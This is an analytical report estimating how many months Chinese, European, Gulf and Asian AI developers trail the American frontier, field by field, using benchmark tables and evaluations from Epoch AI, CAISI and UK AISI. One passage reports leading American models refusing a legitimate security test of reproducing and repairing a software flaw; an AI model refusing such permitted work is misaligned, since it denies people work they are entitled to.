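A country's overall lag is an average across fields, and its developers may be much closer to the frontier in some fields than in others. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was 4.4 months behind the American frontier on the ECI. It was about seven months behind on very hard mathematics and wasn't behind at designing web pages. To estimate how soon Chinese companies will match an American model at a particular kind of work, we need the lag for that kind of work.

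### How to calculate a lag for one field

The simplest way to measure a lag is to compare dates on one benchmark at a time. *how far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, does this for 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. This gives about 110 measurements. From mid-2024 onwards, the results are almost the same when the only open-weight models counted are Chinese.

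The method measures how long a gap lasted once a new model has closed it, so it tends to give longer lags than Epoch AI's daily average. A single release can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. For example, Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month measurement on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, though a co-author agreed in the comments that the model itself was less than ten months behind. The post's figures are therefore best compared with each other.

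A single benchmark is also noisy. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to pool several benchmarks from one field. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates every model's capability using only that field's benchmarks. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The scores can't show whether mathematics is advancing faster than coding, because Epoch AI scales them so that every field rises at the same overall pace.

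The leader may also differ between fields. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also led in mathematics, with 170 points, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. China's lag is therefore mostly behind OpenAI in mathematics and often behind Anthropic in software.

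### Mathematics and science

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gives scores on nine tests, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
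| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is within about two points of the best American score on each contest-mathematics test and about four points behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These tests are close to saturated, so they measure the lag poorly. FrontierScience is more useful because even Mythos Preview gets a sixth of it wrong. CAISI used the part with short-answer questions from science olympiads, where GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 4.5 points, about the size of the statistical error in the difference. In May, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test. Chinese models therefore seem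 fairly close on exam-style science, even when the test isn't easy.

The gap is wider in harder mathematics. A typical problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On Tier 4, the most difficult part, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

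The lag depends on when an American model first passed 39%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a score of 32% for that model, which came out on December 11, 2025. scaling01 noted that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, released the same day. Kimi K3 therefore scored between two models that were both seven months old, so its lag on this test was about seven months.

One weakness of this estimate is that Tier 4 has at most 50 problems, so the seven-point gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.2 is about three problems. Epoch AI also found and corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised all scores, so results from the old and new versions aren't comparable. The GPT-5.2 score is from the new version, and the Kimi K3 score probably is too.

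American companies differ widely on this test as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three weeks before GPT-5.2 and scored only 5%. If OpenAI had not been so strong in mathematics, China's lag there might have been much shorter.

V4 Pro's lag on ARC-AGI-2 was short despite a large score gap, because American scores on this test had risen very quickly. V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's May evaluation, 33 points below GPT-5.5. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* calculated that V4 Pro would have crossed thresholds that the best American models first crossed five months earlier, in November 2025, and one of the paper's authors agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 score about six points higher on the public leaderboard than in CAISI's evaluation, so V4 Pro's official score might be higher too. Five months is still a reasonable estimate, and is shorter than the eight months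 CAISI gives for V4 Pro overall.

### Coding

On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On the private PortBench, they scored 42% and 61%. The gap widens from 12 points to 19, possibly because Z.ai trained its model on the public test.

Measured by odds of success, GLM-5.2 was no further behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench, a private test, than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. Odds are a better comparison than percentage points because gaps in points tend to look smaller when both scores are high. On SWE-Bench Verified, the odds are about 3 to 1 for GLM-5.2 and 6.8 to 1 for Opus 4.8, a ratio of 2.2. On PortBench they are 0.72 to 1 and 1.54 to 1, also a ratio of 2.2. The calculation is rough, since PortBench gives partial credit for each program.

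Against GPT-5.5, however, the odds ratio rises from 1.4 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, to 5 on the private one, PortBench. But GPT-5.5 also goes from six points behind Opus 4.8 to 17 ahead between the two tests. Either the tests measure different skills, or Anthropic's models have benefited from the public test as well.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. SWE-Bench Verified scores rose from 79% for Opus 4.6 in CAISI's May table to 87% for Opus 4.8 in the July table, while PortBench scores rose only from 60% to 61%. If a Chinese company's model had improved only on the public test, many people would have called it contamination.

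PortBench does show that GLM-5.2 was behind at this kind of programming. Opus 4.6 scored much higher and came out more than four months before GLM-5.2, so the lag on PortBench was at least that long.

Chinese models have done much better at building web pages. In Arena's ranking of front-end code, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. The Decoder reported that no Chinese model had led this ranking before. Under the usual Elo formula, a 48-point lead means voters would choose Kimi K3's page over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. A month earlier, another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had come second to Fable 5 in Arena's web development ranking, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

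Kimi K3 also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. This skill is especially valuable, according to scaling01, because faster code saves time and money in AI research. The lag within coding alone therefore ranged from zero to more than four months in the summer of 2026.

### Agent work

When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the company itself thought Chinese developers were falling further behind at agent work. It said closed models were showing "substantially stronger advantages on increasingly complex tasks", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*.

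Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was further behind on METR's software tasks than on the ECI, a general index of capability. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 58 minutes and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, according to a comment on *how far behind are open models*. That put it level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then more than eight months old. On the ECI, it was within a point of o3, a newer and stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

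In Artificial Analysis's results for GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Kimi K3 scored 1,668 points, far above the 1,190 that Kimi K2.6 scored three months earlier. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 (1,600), and only Claude Fable 5 (1,760) scored higher among the models compared. Fable 5 was 37 days old at the time, so the lag on this test may have been little more than a month. Kimi K3 also came first on a test of automating work in business software and second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks.

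Tax work gives the opposite result. In Surge AI's test of AI tax agents, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. No Chinese model passed more than 1.6%, and Kimi K3 passed none. An attempt must earn at least 95% on a detailed scoring guide to pass, so a model that earned 90% every time would score zero. The test thus measures whether a model can do a long job almost perfectly. Some leading American models are bad at this too, with GPT-6 Astra passing 4.8% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%.

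Both results can be correct. An answer with one serious mistake may win a vote against an answer with two, even though both would fail a strict pass mark. Comparison by votes is more useful to a firm that has people check every result, while a strict pass mark is more useful to a firm that wants the agent to work unsupervised.

### Cyber tasks

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. The estimate comes from two kinds of test, and the lag differs between them.

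The first was a set of 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both four months older. UK AISI found that it kept up with them at all four levels of difficulty, although eight tasks are too few to say much about the highest level. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

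The second kind of test used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to complete a long series of steps without help (32 in the main network). GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier in cyber tasks. The published range of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2. For V4 Pro, the range would be five months to more than seven.

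How much the lag has shrunk also depends on the test. On the short tasks it is four or five months, clearly less than the earlier six to ten, but on the networks it is seven months, which is within the earlier range. UK AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them than networks.

CAISI found a similar result in its own tests. It fitted a separate ability scale for cyber tasks and found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. GLM-5.2's overall lag in the same assessment was six months, so cyber was one of its better fields by lag.

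Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the frontier. On the main simulated network, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-protected real one because nobody defends it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

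The testers also used ExploitBench, which awards points for progress on 41 software problems. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most difficult stage on any problem, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. These results are preliminary, and GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little.

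### Images and video

Image understanding is harder to compare because many of the available scores come from developers. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 12 image tests, but chose the tests itself. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, which collects scores for pairs of models, lists 82.1% for GPT-5.2 and 77.5% for Kimi K2.5 on CharXiv-R, a test of reasoning about scientific charts. Kimi K2.5 had not caught up with GPT-5.2, which was less than seven weeks older, but the scores don't show which earlier American model it had matched.

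Chinese companies have at times led in video generation. Two Chinese video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, came out in early 2026. When the best model is Chinese, the lag to measure is how long American companies take to match it. Rankings of video models usually come from people voting between two clips made from the same instructions, so they partly reflect taste, as Arena's do.

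These strengths hardly affect the most widely used estimates of China's lag. The ECI only includes tests with scores between zero and 100%, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on votes, such as Arena's web development ranking. CAISI's tests don't cover image understanding or video generation. An index that gave weight to web design and video would probably show a shorter lag for China.

### Why the lag differs by field

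The table below lists estimated lags by type of task. The rows involve different Chinese models, so some of the variation reflects progress between November 2025 and July 2026.

| Kind of task | Chinese model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end web pages | Kimi K3 | ahead of Claude Fable 5 | none |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | Kimi K3 | between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | about 1 month |
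| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | V4 Pro | level with the best models of November 2025 | about 5 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Kimi K3 | between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | about 7 months |
| Software tasks (METR) | Kimi K2 Thinking | level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 8 months |

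The results only partly fit one possible explanation, that the training methods companies have published, such as DeepSeek's for R1, work best on problems with checkable answers. The gaps are small in contest mathematics and FrontierScience, which fits. But Chinese models are much further behind on FrontierMath and PortBench, where a program also checks the answers, and Kimi K3 led in web design, which has no correct answer.

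A task's difficulty may affect the lag more than whether its answer can be checked. Since a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, a developer with a weaker base model will find it easier to improve on contest problems than on problems that take an expert several days. This would explain why the same company can be level with the leader on one mathematics test and seven months behind on another.

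Another explanation is that Chinese companies lack the computing power needed to train on long tasks, where every attempt produces a lot of text. GLM-5.2 lags by four months on short cyber tasks and almost seven on simulated networks, which fits this explanation. So does CAISI's table, in which the three largest gaps to the best American model are all on tests that require many steps.

There is less evidence that computing power is the cause. UK AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck on the networks because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Kimi K3's second place on a private test of long office tasks suggests that Chinese developers can do well on such work with the chips they have. A July 2026 update also raised DeepSeek's V4 Flash by ten points on Artificial Analysis's index, mostly through better agent work, according to *DeepSeek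 Flash rivals Gemini Flash and Luna*. If the update used the same base model, as its name suggests, the improvement didn't require repeating the most expensive stage of training. DeepSeek planned to spend more on that stage after V3.2, but The Decoder reported that the aim was to fix gaps in the model's knowledge.

The third explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, and private tests reveal this. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI and co-founded Anthropic, suspected Kimi K3's developers of this, and thezvi thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

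Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the roughly four-month difference between private and public tests. All the benchmarks in the post's "reasoning" category are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as tuning. Testers also avoid sending private questions to Chinese developers' servers and use other hosts, which may run the models slightly worse. When Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, the host failed to answer so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If that access has helped OpenAI's models, the measured lag is longer than the real one.

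In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was also far behind the best American models on both cyber tests, even though those tests are public. Tuning probably explains part of the longer lag on private tests, but nobody has separated its effect from those of difficulty and hosting.

Sudden gains by the leaders explain some of the unevenness. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had matched the models from just before the jump, so it was only four months behind in cyber but had less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. UK AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to match the newer models. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July, three months after the jump.

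## Developers in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and India

Independent test scores allow a rough estimate of the lag for two developers outside the United States and China. The French company Mistral is about eight to 11 months behind the American frontier, and the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi is probably nine months or more behind. China's lag is around six months. The evidence does not allow an estimate for Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan or India.

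### Training from scratch and adapting someone else's model

A developer that trains a model *from scratch* starts with random parameters and does all the training itself. It is cheaper to download an open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models, and train it further on new data, because the original developer has already paid for most of the computing.

An adapted model's lag mostly shows how quickly its developer got access to someone else's work. Suppose a company had downloaded Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, the date by which Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights, and released it under a new name. Without training anything, that company would have been less than five months behind the American frontier, closer than Mistral is now.

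A tester can measure what a developer contributed by adapting an existing model by running the original and adapted versions on the same tests and comparing their scores. If the original scores 150 on the ECI and the adapted version scores 151, the developer's work added about one point.

Access to other developers' weights can also end. Moonshot hasn't published the weights of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). That model scored 46 in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* from late October 2026, while the best open-weight model scored 32. A company that depends on other developers' weights has to start from the lower-scoring model.

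### Mistral

Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large models and trains its flagships from scratch. The table below applies Epoch AI's matching rule to three of its earlier models, using the May 2026 edition of the ECI.

| Mistral model | ECI score | First American model more than a point better | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (February 26, 2024) | 121.1 | GPT-4 (March 14, 2023) | 11.5 months |
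| Mistral Large 2, updated (November 18, 2024) | 128.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20, 2024) | 5.0 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 7, 2025) | 135.4 | o1-mini (September 12, 2024) | 7.8 months |

In late 2024, Mistral was about level with the Chinese companies. Its updated Large 2 scored half a point less than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was two months older. DeepSeek then released R1, and Mistral Medium 3 scored over four points less than R1 despite coming out more than three months later.

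Medium 3 scored a point higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then six and a half months old. But OpenAI's first reasoning models already scored higher than that version of Claude when it came out, so Mistral's lag behind the frontier was longer, almost eight months. Medium 3's score is also very uncertain, with Epoch AI giving an interval of 126.5 to 140.4 points, which corresponds to a lag of anywhere from under five months to more than a year.

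Mistral previewed its current flagship, Large 4, on October 6, 2026, after both the May and September editions of the ECI. The model has one trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral published the weights on October 29, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026).

Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the Large 4 preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index. That was the best result for any model from outside the US and China, but Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all had open models with higher scores. By the end of the month, the preview's score was 25 because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of its index, in which 60% of the tests have private questions or answers.

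That percentage comes from Le Fil IA, a French site that publishes AI-written news without human review. It also reports that 12 open-weight models lost 12 to 16 points each, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Either harder questions or tuning to public tests could explain the difference.

Artificial Analysis hasn't published scores on the new index for many older American models, so we can't simply look up which one Large 4 matches. But we can estimate a range by comparing it with two Chinese models whose position is better known:

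- **At least eight months.** The preview scored lower than Moonshot's open model, presumably Kimi K3. The first American model clearly better than Kimi K3 came out on March 5, 2026, almost eight months before Mistral published Large 4's weights.
- **At most 11 months.** Large 4 scores 26 on the new index, three points more than an August update of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The original V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, and American models clearly passed that level in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro.

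This estimate is rough because it combines two indexes that weight fields differently. It also assumes that the August update didn't make V4 Pro worse.

Mistral's lag is probably shorter in coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test by the company Cognition, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4, 19.3% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 17.3% for Kimi K3. On another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score from 28% to 41%. On the overall index, though, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the preview 25 points and the finished model only 26. Mistral also chose which coding results to publish. One of them is a blind comparison by Surge AI, in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's on 78% of prompts.

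### The Gulf

Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, founded the Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. The institute has staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (Cornelißen, 2026, *K2 Horizon*), so its results don't reflect only the talent available in the Gulf.

MBZUAI started by adapting a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, to make K2 Think, a reasoning model that it released with the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 in September 2025. A year later, MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Four of them share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, according to *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026).

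24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported that the largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index on the day of its release, 30 points more than its predecessor. In late October it scored 18, again because the index had changed and not the model. Artificial Analysis's *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows that new versions of the index were announced on September 4 and September 7, and a larger revision followed in October. Comparing K2 Horizon's 47 with Large 4's 38 would therefore put the two models in the wrong order. On the October version, Large 4 leads by 26 to 18.

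In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index. If Artificial Analysis used the same version of the index until early September, K2 Horizon was weaker than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That puts K2 Horizon at least 8.7 months behind the frontier at its release. The lag could be much longer, because we can't tell from these scores which older American model K2 Horizon matched.

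It is unusually easy to check whether K2 Horizon was developed independently. The Abu Dhabi institute publishes training logs, code and intermediate versions from every stage as well as the finished weights, so outsiders can follow how the model developed. Cornelißen found that the promised training data were missing at release, but Xing's November paper lists them among the published material. By comparison, Mistral publishes Large 4's finished weights and says that it trained the model from scratch.

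Abu Dhabi has a second developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models. In 2023, TII released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. Its newer Falcon-H1R-7B has only seven billion parameters, and Artificial Analysis lists it without a score on the current index.

HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. Saudi researchers built some early versions of ALLaM on Meta's Llama 2 and trained another from scratch, so anyone measuring Saudi Arabia's lag would first have to establish which kind they are testing. There is no sound basis for estimating either TII's or HUMAIN's lag in months.

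### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's government runs a competition to develop national, or "sovereign", foundation models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and the AI subsidiary of the games company NC. The teams receive support such as access to chips and data, and the government eliminates some teams at each stage.

The first elimination showed how hard it is to define "from scratch". In January 2026, the government dropped Naver, one of the country's strongest AI companies, partly because its entry used the weights of a Qwen component that processes images. Naver had trained the language model itself. Whether such a model counts as Korean depends on which matters more, who did most of the work or whether the developer could have managed without foreign weights. To measure independent ability, a tester could leave out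 the image tasks and score the rest.

Artificial Analysis lists LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X-K2, Upstage's Solar Open2 250B and the start-up Motif Technologies' Motif 3, but gives none of them a score on its October index. This doesn't mean they are weak, since OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.3 Codex have no score there either. The evidence is not enough to estimate South Korea's lag.

Japan's main developers take different approaches. Preferred Networks trained its PLaMo models from scratch, and NTT did the same with tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a single chip. Rakuten built its first published model, Rakuten AI 7B, on Mistral 7B. Sakana AI is best known for methods of combining existing models, and a high score for such a combination would reflect Sakana's skill at combining models more than Japan's ability to train them. The evidence doesn't support an estimate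 of Japan's lag either.

India has moved from adapting models to training its own. In May 2025, the start-up Sarvam released Sarvam-M, built on a small Mistral model. In 2026 it released two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, gives Sarvam and other developers subsidised access to chips. It also supports BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that builds models for Indian languages. Artificial Analysis lists Sarvam 105B, again without a score, so India's lag is unknown too.

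Filling these gaps wouldn't take much work. A tester could run K-EXAONE 2.0, PLaMo and Sarvam 105B on four benchmarks, the ECI's minimum, and then calculate each model's lag with the method used for China.

### How to score developers with other aims

Many of these developers have goals other than building the world's most capable model. Some want a model that works well in a local language or runs on cheap hardware. Others want to keep sensitive data under their own control. Their measured lag behind the frontier is still accurate, but it doesn't show whether they have met those goals.

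The fairest test of a local-language model uses questions originally written in that language, because translated questions often keep their American subject matter, such as US law. Testers should then give American models the same questions and compare release dates as usual. A Korean model could be a year behind on general tasks but ahead of every American model on Korean law. Artificial Analysis's index wouldn't show this, because none of its nine tests is specifically about local languages. Epoch AI likewise warns that highly specialised models may score low on the ECI despite being very capable in their field.

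A small model's lag should be measured from the first model of similar size to reach the same score. Speed and cost also matter. K2 Horizon produced 681 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis's tests, about eight times as many as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the index with 59 points. K2 Horizon may be the better choice for a company that needs millions of simple answers.

Mistral's main selling point is the control it gives customers. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. For these businesses, the alternatives are other models they can run themselves. Several Chinese models are stronger, but for a business that won't use them, Large 4 is the best choice on the index, one point ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scores 25. Large 4 is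 Mistral's best model, whereas Meta also has a closed model that scores 50.

For some tasks, control over a model can matter more than its ability. One cybersecurity test requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral says Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. A security firm that needs this work may reasonably prefer Large 4. But as Maier points out, the result doesn't show that Mistral is ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI in cyber ability. On Artificial Analysis's broader cyber index, Large 4 scored 51% according to Mistral's own chart, behind open-weight models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%).

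### Why they are further behind than China

The table below compares the regions. The scores are from Artificial Analysis's index in late October 2026, when the leading American model scored 59.

| Region | Leading models | Index score | Lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | about 6 months (3 to 9) |
| Europe | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | about 8 to 11 months |
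| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | probably 9 months or more |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | – | no estimate |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X-K2, Solar Open2 250B, Motif 3 | – | no estimate |
| Japan | PLaMo, tsuzumi 2 | – | no estimate |
| India | Sarvam 105B | – | no estimate |

When Mistral fell behind Chinese developers, its problem was algorithmic efficiency, not the size of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, almost three times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, which scored slightly higher. Five weeks after Mistral released the updated Large 2, DeepSeek released V3, which scored four points higher and took less than a sixth as much compute to train.

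The same seems to be true of Large 4. Mistral trained it on about 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which took roughly two months according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). If the chips ran at a third of their rated 16-bit speed, as DeepSeek's did for V3, the training used about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than the roughly 10^25 used in the main training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is six months older and scores only modestly lower.

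Computing power probably matters more for K2 Horizon. If the largest model is one of the four that used the full 22-trillion-token corpus, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the estimate for Large 4. TII's Falcon 180B had already used slightly more in 2023. Developers also need chips for experiments and reinforcement learning, so the size of a single run doesn't fully show whether Mistral is short of computing power. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench jumped after only three more weeks of training, which suggests that Mistral would have benefited from more chips.

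Mistral now has more money for chips and salaries. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of over €21 billion, according to yam News' *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Most of that money came too late to affect Large 4, so Mistral's next flagship will be a better test of whether a lack of funding was the obstacle. Money and chips aren't enough by themselves, since Nvidia has plenty of both and its Nemotron 3 Ultra scores only 12 on the index.

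The evidence on talent is thin. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Abu Dhabi institute recruits in Silicon Valley and Paris. Both can evidently hire experienced researchers, but this doesn't show whether they have enough.

The EU's economy is about as large as China's, so the size of the home market can't explain Europe's position. Market size may matter more for South Korea, where a company has far fewer potential customers who need a model in Korean, but this can't be tested without a measured lag for South Korea.

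The number of serious competitors may explain more. In late October, eight Chinese companies had a model that scored higher than Large 4: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Ant Group, MiniMax and StepFun. Europe depends much more on one company, Mistral, whose previous flagship, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same index. Europe's lag was therefore probably much longer until October, and it will grow again until Mistral or another European developer releases a better model.

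## Published methods, open weights and the falling cost of a given capability

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, so a follower can eventually afford what only the leader could afford before, even without copying the leader's outputs. Better methods reduce the compute needed, and they spread to other developers through papers, published weights and code, researchers who change jobs, and the news that a method works.

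### How methods spread

Methods spread most directly through technical papers. When Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 in 2025, it started from the design DeepSeek had described for V3 half a year earlier, keeping the compressed attention but using 384 experts instead of 256. Moonshot took its optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters during training, from outside China. Keller Jordan had published the original version, Muon, with code in late 2024, after testing it on small models. Moonshot adapted it for larger ones and reported that it needed about half as much compute as the standard optimizer.

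Papers tend to describe a model's design in more detail than its training data, and the data may matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while newer designs and training settings reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, public recipes and datasets together made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or almost twice as efficient each year. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a millionth of what DeepSeek's V4 Pro took, so the relative gains may differ for large models.

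Published weights save a follower the most expensive stage of training. They help most with catching up to the best open-weight model and do little for a Chinese company trying to match a closed American one. Published training code helps at every level. For example, ByteDance's reinforcement learning library veRL saves a small team months of writing its own software.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. Neither company had set a Chinese record on the ECI by September 2026, so these moves don't explain the national lag. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about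 a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek therefore didn't depend mainly on people returning from the US, although a few well-placed researchers could have brought back a lot of knowledge.

A follower also benefits from knowing that a result is possible. If only one in ten research directions works and each costs the same to test, a company that knows which one works can skip 90% of the spending. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot presented its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Both companies had used fairly simple reinforcement learning, and neither could have learned the method from the other's finished paper. But both had known for four months that OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning.

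### Attempts to reproduce R1

DeepSeek's paper on R1 allowed outsiders to test whether a published method is enough to reproduce a capability. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the method to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Their project, TinyZero, cost less than $30. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters learned to check and revise their answers, while one with 0.5 billion just guessed. This showed only that the basic method worked on one simple game.

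ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported a harder test in March 2025. Their project, DAPO, started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had also trained this model in one of its experiments, reaching 47% on the 2024 AIME. The DAPO team's first attempt with DeepSeek's published algorithm reached only 30%. After several changes, such as skipping questions that the model always or never solved, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

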